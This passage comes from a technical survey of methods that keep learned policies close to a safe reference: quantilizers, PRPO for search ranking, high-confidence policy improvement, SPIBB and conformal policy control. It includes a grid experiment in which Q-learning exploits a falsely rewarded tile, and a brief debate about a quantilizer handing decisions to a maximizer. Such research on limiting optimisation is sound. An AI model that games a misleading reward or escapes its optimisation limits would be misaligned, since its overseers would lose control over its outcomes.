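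On the news site, the rare headline makes up the entire top tenth of the reference distribution, so a quantilizer with a cap of 10 shows it every time. A cap protects against bad actions only to the extent that the reference policy rarely takes them.

### How tight the cap should be

A quantilizer imitates the reference policy at $q = 1$ and becomes a maximizer as $q$ approaches zero. Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization* that the values in between give the best available trade-offs between estimated utility and guaranteed protection.

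Choosing a point on that curve requires a rough idea of how wrong the estimates are. Suppose they exceed the true values by $k$ on average under the reference policy, counting underestimates as zero. Because overestimation counted this way is never negative, it averages at most $k/q$ under the quantilizer. The average true value under the quantilizer is then at least the average estimate in the top share, minus $k/q$.

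Suppose the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and $k$ is 0.01. Imitation then guarantees a true value of at least 0.49. Actions chosen from the top 14% have an average estimate of 0.93, and their true value could be at most 0.07 lower, so the guarantee rises to 0.86. Actions chosen from the top 1% have an average estimate of 0.995, but their true value could be lower by 1, which leaves no guarantee. In this example, some optimisation improves the guarantee, but too much makes it worse than imitation's. $k$ can't come from the reward signal, so someone has to check how good the reference policy's actions really were.

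Everitt and colleagues tested a version of the idea in a small grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four others had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes observed reward, spent nearly all its time on the false tile and averaged a true reward of 0.01 to 0.03 per step. Their quantilising agent explored the grid, picked a tile at random from those whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. With a threshold of 0.2, it averaged a true reward of 0.38, 0.59 and 0.74 per step with one, two and four good tiles. Choosing evenly among the good tiles and the false one would give 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72.

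The results varied a lot between runs because an agent that picks the false tile stays on it. With a single good tile, agents did much worse at the higher thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, averaging 0.13 and 0.05. Randomising over the best-looking options helps when most of them are actually good.

Everitt and colleagues' regret bound makes that condition explicit. Suppose at most 0.1% of states have a false reward, the agent can stay in any state, and at least 3.2% of states have a reward of 0.968 or more. A random choice among those high-reward states then picks one with a false reward at most 0.1/3.2 of the time, or about 3.2%. The average true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or 0.94. This is the ratio-cap argument with a uniform choice among all states as the reference policy.

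### Where quantilizers fail

Critics object that a system aiming for "good enough" results might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good result. MIRI replies that handing decisions to a maximizer is itself an action, and a quantilizer will rarely take it if it is very unlikely under the reference distribution.

Taylor concedes that much depends on that distribution, and identifies two situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. The first is repeated choice. A quantilizer that picks from the top eighth in each of two decisions can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely, so the cap of 8 on each decision is misleading if the harm comes only from that pair. Applying the quantilizer to pairs of decisions restores the cap of 8, but for long sequences the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

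The second arises when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of the reference policy's actions gain 100 and half lose 100, so it breaks even on average. Its expected loss, ignoring gains, is 50. A cap of 2 allows that loss to reach 100, and a policy guided by a misleading utility function can reach it by taking only the harmful actions. The reference policy was acceptable because its gains offset its losses, but the cap on losses does not preserve those gains.

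GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry in an online forum's topic index, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. When $q$ is moderate, a quantilizer is easy enough to approximate by drawing a few thousand actions from the reference policy, scoring them, and picking at random from the best 1%. Picking from the best one in a million this way takes at least a million draws for every decision.

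### Why PPO's ratio fails for rankings

In search, this problem involves an enormous number of possible actions. Gupta and colleagues apply clipping to search with proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), which keeps the production ranker as a fixed reference but changes the ratio.

PPO's ratio compares the probabilities of whole actions, and here an action is an entire ranking. There are 1,860,480 ways to choose and order five results from 20 documents. A logging policy that spread its probability evenly would give each ranking less than one chance in a million, and a realistic one gives most rankings practically none, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero for almost every action. Small changes also compound. If a new policy is 10% more likely to make the same choice at each of the five positions, that ranking becomes 61% more likely, which is far outside PPO's usual clipping range.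 The ratio also treats two rankings that differ only in the fifth result as unrelated actions.

Gupta and colleagues instead compare how prominently the two policies display each document. Ranking metrics give a weight to every position, and the expected weight of document $d$ under a policy is its metric weight, $\omega(d)$. For a given query, the usefulness of the ranking is

$$U(\pi) = \sum_d \omega(d \mid \pi)\, R(d)$$

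where $R(d)$ is the probability that the document is relevant. One common metric, discounted cumulative gain, sets the weight to $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, which is 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place and 0.32 in eighth. PRPO's ratio is $\omega(d)/\omega_0(d)$, the document's weight under the new policy divided by its weight under the logging policy. With these weights, moving a document from eighth place to first gives a ratio of only 3.17, however improbable the full ranking was.

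### PRPO's clipped objective

The method also needs an estimate of how relevant each document is. Gupta and colleagues mainly use a doubly robust estimate, which starts from a model's prediction and corrects it using the clicks. They assume that a user clicks on a document at position $k$ with probability $\alpha_k R(d) + \tau_k$, where $\tau_k$ reflects trust bias, the tendency to click on a result just because it is near the top. Take a query that appears $n$ times in the log. Let $\hat R(d)$ be the predicted relevance, $c_i$ be 1 if the user clicked on the document the $i$-th time and 0 otherwise, $k_i$ its position that time, and $\rho_0(d)$ its average $\alpha_k$ under the logging policy. Then the estimate is

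$$r(d) = \omega_0(d)\left[\hat R(d) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i - \alpha_{k_i}\hat R(d) - \tau_{k_i}}{\rho_0(d)}\right]$$

The fraction compares the clicks with the number the prediction implies. The estimated relevance can be negative, even though relevance is a probability. For example, suppose a document always appears in second place, where $\alpha$ is 0.53 and $\tau$ is 0.26, and the model predicts a relevance of 0.5. This implies that 52.5% of users should click on it. If only 20% do, the correction is (0.2 − 0.525)/0.53 = −0.61, and the estimated relevance is 0.5 − 0.61 = −0.11.

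PRPO multiplies each $r(d)$ by the document's weight ratio after applying the clipping function

$$f(x, \epsilon_-, \epsilon_+, r) = \begin{cases} \min(x, \epsilon_+)\, r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ \max(x, \epsilon_-)\, r & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

and its objective is the sum over all queries and documents:

$$\hat U_{\text{PRPO}}(\pi) = \sum_{d} f\!\left(\frac{\omega(d)}{\omega_0(d)},\, \epsilon_-,\, \epsilon_+,\, r(d)\right)$$

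The limits $\epsilon_-$ and $\epsilon_+$ are ratios, unlike PPO's $\epsilon$, which is a distance from 1. Otherwise the function works like PPO's, with documents in place of actions.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with an upper limit of 1.15. For a document with $r = 1$ that the logging policy placed eighth, discounted cumulative gain gives these values:

| New rank | Weight ratio | Clipped ratio |
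|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 1.15 |

Without clipping, the objective rewards every step the document moves up the ranking. With clipping, the gains stop at rank 5. Gupta and colleagues write that there is no incentive to move the document above rank 6, but moving it from rank 6 to rank 5 still brings a small gain, from 1.13 to 1.15. For a document that started at rank 6, the gains stop at rank 4, and for one that started at rank 4, they stop at rank 3.

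The gradient is easy to compute:

$$\nabla \hat U_{\text{PRPO}}(\pi) = \sum_d \mathbb{1}_d\; r(d)\; \nabla\!\left[\frac{\omega(d)}{\omega_0(d)}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_d$ is 1 if $r(d)$ is positive and the ratio is at most $\epsilon_+$, or if $r(d)$ is negative and the ratio is at least $\epsilon_-$. Otherwise it is 0. The training algorithm computes its usual gradient but leaves out documents whose ratio has already passed the limit in the direction given by the sign of $r(d)$.

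PRPO also works with other relevance estimates. *Proximal Ranking Policy Optimization for Practical Safety in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024), a shorter account of the method, sets $r(d)$ to the number of clicks, reweighted for position. That estimate is never negative, so only the upper limit has any effect.

### The safety theorem and its proof

Gupta and colleagues describe PRPO as unconditionally safe because it makes no assumptions about user behavior. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns one query, the logging policy's ranking $y_0$ and the ranking $y^*$ that maximizes the PRPO objective. Assume that $r(d)$ is not zero for any document. Then for any tolerance $\Delta \ge 0$ there are limits $\epsilon_-$ and $\epsilon_+$ for which

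$$|U(y_0) - U(y^*)| \le \Delta$$

The proof sets both limits to 1. A document with a positive $r$ then has a clipped ratio of $\min(x, 1)$, so moving it up the ranking gains nothing and moving it down lowers the objective. The reverse holds for a document with a negative $r$. Gupta and colleagues conclude that any change to the ranking makes the objective worse, so the best ranking is the original one. The difference in usefulness is then zero, which is within any tolerance.

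One step of this argument is not quite right, because swapping a document that has a positive $r$ with one above it that has a negative $r$ changes neither term. The new ranking ties with the old one, so the theorem also needs a rule that breaks ties in favor of the logging policy. The assumption that $r(d)$ is never zero also serves to prevent ties, since a document with $r(d) = 0$ could move without affecting the objective. In the version based on reweighted clicks, every document with no clicks violates this assumption.

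A more serious limitation is that the theorem only asserts that some suitable setting exists, and the proof chooses the setting that leaves the safe policy unchanged. Any learning method with such a setting satisfies a theorem of this form. The proof gives no formula for the possible loss at limits such as 0.87 and 1.15. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they use the extreme case, and write that other settings bound the difference less tightly, citing their experiments. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025), a doctoral thesis, restates the theorem with the same proof.

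A formula does exist if the limits bind the deployed ranker itself. Suppose every document keeps at least a fraction $\epsilon_-$ of its original weight. Because relevance is never negative,

$$U(\pi) = \sum_d \omega(d)\,R(d) \;\ge\; \epsilon_- \sum_d \omega_0(d)\,R(d) = \epsilon_-\, U(\pi_0)$$

With a lower limit of 0.87, the ranker can lose at most 13% of its usefulness, whatever the clicks were. The upper limit similarly bounds harm. If no document can exceed 1.15 times its original weight, fraudulent documents can't get more than 1.15 times their original prominence in total.

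PRPO does not have this guarantee, because the best ranking under its clipped objective can still place documents outside the limits. But enforcing the limits would leave little room to change the top results. With discounted cumulative gain and a range of 0.87 to 1.15, a ranker that always returns the same order could not move any of the top three results, and one that randomises could swap the first two only about a quarter of the time.

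### Results when clicks follow the assumed model

The experiments use three public datasets, Yahoo! Webscope, MSLR-WEB30k and Istella, in which people graded the relevance of documents to search queries from 0 to 4. Gupta and colleagues trained a production ranker on 3% of the training queries and used it as the safe reference. They then simulated users who saw its top five results and clicked according to the trust-bias model. When a document is ranked first, these users click on it 65% of the time if it is completely irrelevant and always if it is perfectly relevant. When it is ranked fifth, those rates fall to 8% and 60%.

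The researchers trained new rankers on logs of between 100 and a billion simulated queries, then scored each ranker's top five results against the human grades. PRPO's limits started at 1 and widened as the log grew.

With fewer than 100,000 queries, unprotected doubly robust learning produced rankers much worse than the one already in production. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because the model that predicts relevance makes large errors when clicks are scarce. PRPO was as good as the production ranker within about 500 queries on all three datasets. With very large logs, it matched unprotected learning, which by then performed almost as well as a ranker trained directly on the human grades.

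PRPO needed as many as 500 queries, which is a little surprising because with 100 queries both limits are 1, and by the theorem the best ranking is then the production ranker's own. However, the theorem applies to the exact optimum for a single query, and the experiment trained one model on all queries by gradient ascent. Such a model probably does not reproduce the production ranking exactly.

The experiment is better evidence about a temporary cap than a fixed one, since the limits already allow tenfold changes at 1,000 queries. When Gupta and colleagues kept both limits at 1, the learned ranker stayed close to the production ranker at every log size and so gained almost nothing from a billion queries. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the relevance estimate assumes, with known values for position and trust bias. The main danger was therefore random error in small logs, and a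 rival method that relies on the click model did about as well as PRPO. The argument for a limit that ignores the data depends on how it performs when the click model is wrong. In that setting, with fixed limits and users who preferred irrelevant documents, PRPO's losses did level off.

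## The view that the permitted drift should depend on the evidence

A limit that doesn't depend on the data stays just as tight when the data are good. Suppose the news site's rare headline had a true click rate of 80% instead of 20%. After a million visits, nobody could seriously doubt that it was better, and showing it every time would get 0.80 clicks per visit. A fixed ratio cap of 1.2 would hold its probability at 0.12, which raises the average only from 0.53 to 0.536. PRPO had the same problem when its limits stayed at 1. Some researchers therefore let the limit depend on the evidence, so that a policy stays near the reference while the log is small and moves further as the log grows.

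### Testing a policy before deploying it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines safety by performance rather than by distance from the old policy. The user chooses a required level of performance, such as that of the current policy, and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most $\delta$. If its candidate policy fails the safety test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use.

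The algorithm uses a fifth of the log to find one promising candidate and the other four fifths to test it. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad policy 5% of the time. If engineers test two policies and deploy whichever passes, the chance of deploying a bad one can rise to 10%. With thousands of policies, the 5% error rate of each test would no longer limit that chance. Splitting the log avoids this problem because only one candidate is tested on the held-out data.

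The test computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance. Each logged run $i$ gives a value $X_i$, which is the run's total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, times the importance ratios of all its actions. With $n$ runs and values truncated at $c$, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(X_i, c) \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,s^2}{n}}$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the truncated values. The last two terms allow for random error and shrink as the log grows. Truncation introduces bias, as it did for the news site, but here the bias is harmless. No $X_i$ is negative, so truncating can only lower the average, and a lower bound is what the test needs.

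Thomas and colleagues never set $c$ below 1, so for the news site with $\delta = 0.05$ and ten visits, the middle term alone subtracts at least 0.96 and no policy could realistically pass. At the original click rates of 50% and 20%, a policy that always shows the common headline really is better, earning 0.50 clicks per visit instead of 0.47. If the log matches the true rates, the bound for this policy passes 0.47 after about 3,100 test visits, or roughly 4,000 visits in total.

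This bound makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it is extremely conservative. Thomas and colleagues tested it on simulated data with a heavy upper tail, like that of reweighted returns. Its permitted error rate was 5%, but it was never wrong in 100,000 trials at each sample size. A bootstrap bound, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, was wrong close to 5% of the time at every size. The bootstrap bound therefore needs less data, but its error rate can exceed $\delta$ for some distributions.

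A small log also causes problems before the test, because the search for a candidate tends to find policies that look excellent on the training data and then fail the test. One version of the algorithm therefore searches only mixtures that follow a new policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old one with probability $1-\alpha$. It chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation, so the data determine how far the candidate may move from the old policy.

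The guarantee covers a single improvement. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of ever accepting an unsafe policy over $k$ improvements was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 improvements.

Long tasks add a further difficulty because the ratios multiply. If each action's squared ratio averages 1.1 under the logging policy, independently of the others, the squared product over 100 actions averages $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. The data needed for a useful bound can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task.

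### Subtracting the uncertainty during training

Swaminathan and Joachims moved the caution into the search itself. Their method, counterfactual risk minimisation, chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat V(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(w r)}{n}}$$

The second term is $\lambda$ times the estimate's standard error. With a suitable $\lambda$, the whole expression is, with high probability, a lower bound on the policy's true performance.

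The penalty discourages large importance ratios because they dominate the variance. An action with probability $p_0$ under the logging policy and $p$ under the new one adds $p_0 (p/p_0)^2 = p^2/p_0$ times its average squared reward to the mean of $(wr)^2$. For the policy that shows each headline half the time, the rare headline adds 0.25/0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the common one adds 0.25/0.9 × 0.5 = 0.14. The rare headline, which a tenth of visitors saw, accounts for more than three quarters of the total. If the site had shown it to only a twentieth of visitors, its contribution would be twice as large.

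On the ten-visit log with the lucky click, $\lambda = 1$ gives these scores:

| Probability of rare headline | Estimate | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (logging policy) | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The policy with the best score shows the rare headline with probability 0.15, so one click moves the policy a little. If the site had recorded 1,000 visits in the same proportions, the standard errors would be about a tenth as large, and the best-scoring policy would show the rare headline every time. That would be right, because 100 clicks from 100 visitors are strong evidence.

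### Copying the reference where data are scarce

A single penalty on the whole policy does not distinguish well-tested changes from untested ones. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) makes that distinction for each action in each state. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the log in each state. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the reference policy does. The remaining probability goes to the well-tested action with the highest estimated value.

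Suppose the reference policy chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first two appear often enough in the data. The new policy keeps the last two at 0.2 and 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.7 to the better of the first two. If that is the second action, its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a ratio of 2.33. The rule therefore fixes the ratio at 1 for rarely seen actions and sets no fixed cap for the others.

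SPIBB estimates values from a model of the environment, built from the observed frequencies of each transition, so it does not multiply ratios along a run. Its theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's performance is no more than $\zeta$ below the reference policy's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi_0)\big)$$

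Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $\hat V$ is the performance predicted by the model. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second subtracts the improvement the model predicts. When the predicted improvement exceeds the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

The required counts are very large. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. If returns lie between −1 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, $N_\wedge$ must be about 33 million for the first term to fall to 0.1. At a more practical threshold of 200, the term is about 40, far above the maximum possible loss of 2.

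The experimental case for SPIBB is much better. Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 trials, each of which generated a log and trained policies on it, and compared the methods by their average results and by the average of their worst 1% of runs. SPIBB did better than existing methods on both measures. A looser variant did better still in most settings. It lets the new policy take an untested action less often than the reference does, but never more often, which is a ratio cap of 1 on untested actions alone. The looser variant was safer in the experiments than the stricter version, although only the stricter version has a safety theorem.

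SPIBB also needs the reference policy's probabilities, which engineers can estimate from the log when they are missing. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) gives the first guarantees for that case. In its experiments, SPIBB with an estimated reference usually performed about as well as the true reference, and a softer version of the algorithm improved on it. The approach worked less well when the log contained few runs.

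### Getting more from each observation

Engineers can reduce the data requirement by using what they already know about the environment. In a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the observations from all states and actions whose outcomes follow the same unknown probabilities. More actions then reach the threshold, and the guarantee still holds because the pooled observations are repetitions of one random experiment. They also discard any action whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst, which requires no data.

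Over 1,024 simulated logs per setting, these changes cut the data needed by a factor of about 100 in several environments. But with pooling, one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the five environments, some of the resulting policies performed worse than the reference, and the drops were larger with pooling. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the environment where Engelen and colleagues tried it.

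All the drops stayed within the allowed loss $\zeta$, but this was a weak test because $\zeta$ was very loose even under the tightest known bound. For rock-paper-scissors, $\zeta$ was about 41 with a threshold of 200 and 19 with a threshold of 1,000. If a win is worth 1 and a defeat −1, going from 20 wins to 20 defeats loses 40, which is still within the limit of about 41.

A second approach adds explicit safety rules. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB falls back on a reference policy it only assumes to be safe. Their method requires a list of unsafe states and of the transitions that can occur. It uses the log to place an interval around each transition probability, with a half-width proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an action seen $N$ times. It then calculates the chance of reaching a target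 without entering an unsafe state, using the worst probabilities inside those intervals, and forbids actions for which that chance is too low. SPIBB then improves the policy using only the remaining actions. In most of the experiments, this prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

Besides low counts, another sign of thin evidence is disagreement among policies that look about equally good. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies choices between two treatments. Its algorithm uses half the data to find the policy that looks best and every other policy that looks nearly as good. It can then abstain where these policies disagree, leaving the decision to a safe default or a human expert. This works when situations are too varied to count, as with individual patients, but it requires a log in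 which every kind of patient had a reasonable chance of receiving either treatment.

### A penalty for search rankings

Search engines have too many possible rankings for counts or whole-action ratios to be useful. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) adapts counterfactual risk minimisation to rankings by comparing policies on how much attention each document receives. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke introduced PRPO a year later.

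Let $\rho(d)$ be the probability that a user examines document $d$ under the new policy, and $\rho_0(d)$ the same probability under the logging policy. Their estimate of performance counts each click $\rho(d)/\rho_0(d)$ times. The examination probabilities for one results page add up to a constant $Z$, the expected number of documents a user examines. Dividing by $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution, $\rho'(d) = \rho(d)/Z$, and the exposure divergence is

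$$d_2(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0) = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_d \rho_0'(d)\left(\frac{\rho'(d)}{\rho_0'(d)}\right)^2$$

This is one plus the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of attention. It equals 1 when the distributions are the same and is close to 1 when the two rankings differ only near the bottom of the page.

The divergence bounds the variance of the estimate. Under the assumed click model, a user clicks on a document with probability $\rho_0(d)$ times its relevance, which is at most $\rho_0(d)$. The variance contributed by a document is therefore at most $\rho_0(d)\,(\rho(d)/\rho_0(d))^2$. Adding up the documents and averaging over $N$ logged queries gives

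$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat U) \le \frac{Z}{N}\, d_2(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0)$$

The last step uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. For an estimate with variance $\sigma^2$, the chance of overshooting by $t$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + t^2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving gives $t = \sigma\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then,

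$$U(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat U(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\; d_2(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0)}$$

and the training algorithm maximizes the right-hand side. The penalty shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many queries make it a tenth as large.

In the simulation Gupta and colleagues used, each page had five results and the user examined the result at rank $k$ with probability $1/k^2$, so $Z$ is 1.46. Clicks were very noisy, because users clicked on 20% of the irrelevant documents they examined and only 30% of the perfectly relevant ones. The expected number of clicks per page was therefore between 0.29 and 0.44, and the best possible ranking would get at most 0.15 more clicks than the worst. With $\delta = 0.05$, raising the divergence from 1 to 2 increases the penalty by 0.11 with 400 queries, which is most of the possible gain from a better ranking, but by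 only 0.0003 with 40 million queries.

These are the scores after 400 queries, using normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top five results, for which a perfect ranking scores 1:

| Method | Yahoo! | MSLR | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production ranker | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
| Reweighted clicks, no penalty | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| Penalty on exposure | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 |
| Penalty on whole rankings | 0.617 | 0.359 | 0.449 |

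The learned ranker matched the production ranker after 125 to 400 queries with the exposure penalty, compared with 1,100 to 11,000 without a penalty. After a billion queries, the scores with and without it differed by no more than 0.001. The penalty on whole rankings made the ranker worse. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to estimating the logging policy from the log, which pushed the ranker to imitate the particular rankings that happened to appear there.

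The bound does not explain these results. Gupta and colleagues write that, with high confidence, rankers trained this way never make the user experience worse. But the bound also subtracts a penalty from the reference ranker's estimated performance, because the reference's divergence is 1, not 0. Maximizing the bound only ensures that the new ranker's lower bound is at least as high as the reference's. With $\delta = 0.05$, the reference's lower bound is $5.27/\sqrt{N}$ below its estimated performance. This gap is 0.26 clicks after 400 queries, which is more than any ranker could lose, and it takes about 280,000 queries to fall to 0.01.

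The bound also has two limitations when used in training. Cantelli's inequality applies to a policy chosen before looking at the log, but the algorithm searches many policies for the one with the highest bound on that same log. Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by setting test data aside. The variance calculation also ignores the randomness in which queries arrive, so strictly the bound covers performance on the logged queries, not on future ones.

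### The doubly robust version and its confidence setting

In their 2024 paper, Gupta and colleagues extended the penalty to the doubly robust estimate and the trust-bias click model that they also used for PRPO. The metric weight $\omega(d)$, here the average of $\alpha_k + \tau_k$ from that click model, replaces the examination probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$U(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat U_{\text{DR}}(\pi) - \Big(1 + \max_k \frac{\tau_k}{\alpha_k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2Z}{N}\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\; d_2(\omega \,\|\, \omega_0)}$$

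The proof again bounds the variance and applies Cantelli's inequality. The 2 appears because both clicks and predicted relevance add variance. The factor in front accounts for clicks that reflect trust instead of relevance. In the simulation, this factor is 2.86. The top position, where trust bias is strongest, determines its value.

The paper's main experiment sets $\delta = 0.95$. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, so this setting guarantees only that it holds with probability at least 5%. The paper correctly describes lower values of $\delta$ as safer, and 0.95 is the least safe of the four values tested. At $\delta = 0.05$ the penalty would be 19 times as large, and shrinking it to the same size would take 361 times as many queries.

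The true success rate may be well above 5%, because Cantelli's inequality covers the worst possible distribution. At $\delta = 0.95$ the penalty is at least 0.23 standard deviations of the estimate. If the errors were normally distributed, a penalty of that size would cover the error about 59% of the time for a policy fixed in advance, which is still far from what most people would call a safety guarantee.

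Even so, the safe doubly robust method matched the production ranker within about 500 queries on all three datasets. Lower values of $\delta$ barely changed the results on Yahoo! and made the rankers somewhat more conservative on the other two. The penalty evidently helps by keeping the ranker near the reference while clicks are scarce, whether or not the probability attached to it is meaningful. The result also depends on the click model being correct, since the penalty fades as the log grows and the method collapsed when the simulated clicks were adversarial.

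Other papers also use high values of $\delta$. When Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with the high-confidence approach of Thomas and colleagues, they searched for the setting at which that approach performed best and reported results for $\delta = 0.9$, a confidence of 10%. Researchers who tune $\delta$ for performance are using it as a penalty weight, so the probability in the theorem is no longer a level of risk they chose.

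### Conformal policy control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the permitted drift from the risk the user will accept. Conformal methods use recorded data to set a threshold that keeps the average error on new cases below a chosen level. Here the threshold is a ratio cap. The method needs a safe policy $\pi_0$, an optimised policy $\pi_t$ trained in any way, and records of a loss, such as complaints, from earlier use. The user sets a tolerance $\alpha$ for the average loss.

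The method first defines a range of policies between the safe one and the optimised one:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) = \frac{\min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big)}{\psi_\beta}$$

The denominator $\psi_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the safe policy when $\beta$ is very small and the optimised policy when it is very large. Because of the rescaling, the deployed policy's ratio to the safe policy can be as high as $\beta/\psi_\beta$, so $\beta$ is not quite the cap.

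For each $\beta$, the method then estimates the average loss by reweighting the recorded losses $\ell_i$. It adds one imaginary record with the largest possible loss, $B$, and the largest possible weight, to allow for the next action, whose loss nobody has seen. With weights $\tilde w$ that sum to 1, the condition is

$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\, \ell_i + \tilde w_{\max} B \;\le\; \alpha$$

The search starts at the safe end and raises $\beta$ until the condition fails, then keeps the last value that passed. Prinster and colleagues' theory covers this choice of $\beta$, which avoids the bias that would come from estimating every candidate's risk and taking the largest $\beta$ that looks safe. That method would favor candidates whose risk happens to be underestimated.

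Suppose the news site has 1,000 visits on record. The common headline drew 9 complaints from 900 visitors, and the rare one drew 10 from 100. The optimised policy shows each headline half the time, and the site will accept complaints on up to 5% of visits. If a policy shows the rare headline with probability $p \ge 0.1$, the left-hand side of the condition is $(10 + 100p)/(1{,}000 + 10p)$. This reaches 5% at $p = 0.40$, which corresponds to $\beta = 3.4$ and an actual ratio of 4.0. With only 100 visits on record and one complaint about each headline, the search would stop at $p = 0.21$, mainly because the imaginary complaint would have much more weight.

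A language model has too many possible outputs for anyone to compute $\psi_\beta$, but the system can use rejection sampling instead. It draws an output from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$; otherwise it draws again. On the news site, it would accept every draw of the common headline and about two thirds of the draws of the rare one. When $\beta$ is small, drawing from the safe policy instead leads to fewer rejections. Either way, the site can change its tolerance without retraining.

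The guarantee, Theorem 4.6, is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_t] \;\le\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $L_t$ is the loss of the deployed policy's next action. It assumes that the safe policy's true average loss is at most $\alpha$, that losses lie between 0 and $B$, that all the policies give positive probability to the same actions, and that some $\beta$ passes the test. The remaining term, $\epsilon$, measures stability. It is the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one record replaces another. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 0.069, so an unstable search can noticeably weaken the promise.

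The theorem has other limits. It uses exact weights, which take too much computation after several rounds of deployment, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. It controls the average risk over possible logs and situations, so the risk can still exceed the tolerance for a policy chosen from one particular log or for one kind of user. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. The tolerance applies only to the recorded loss, so the ratio cap is the only protection against harms that nobody recorded, and on the news site it would let them become four times as frequent.

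In the hardest experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. The task imitates the design of biological molecules, in which many sequences are infeasible. The team repeatedly trained the model on feedback about its own proposals. The share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80% without conformal control. With it, the share followed the chosen tolerance while the quality of the sequences still improved.

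A second experiment used the method to choose which data points to label when training a prediction model, on three datasets and with a tolerance of 0.2. The method kept violations at the target while prediction error fell, and in some cases the final error was lower than without control. A third experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related procedure that removes doubtful claims from finished answers, so it is not evidence about capping a policy.

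Prinster and colleagues also report that moderate control slightly improved the search for good sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible ones. This improvement occurred at tolerances above 0.6, which allow more than half of the proposals to be infeasible. That is acceptable when an infeasible proposal wastes only one evaluation, but few operators of a live service could set the tolerance that high.

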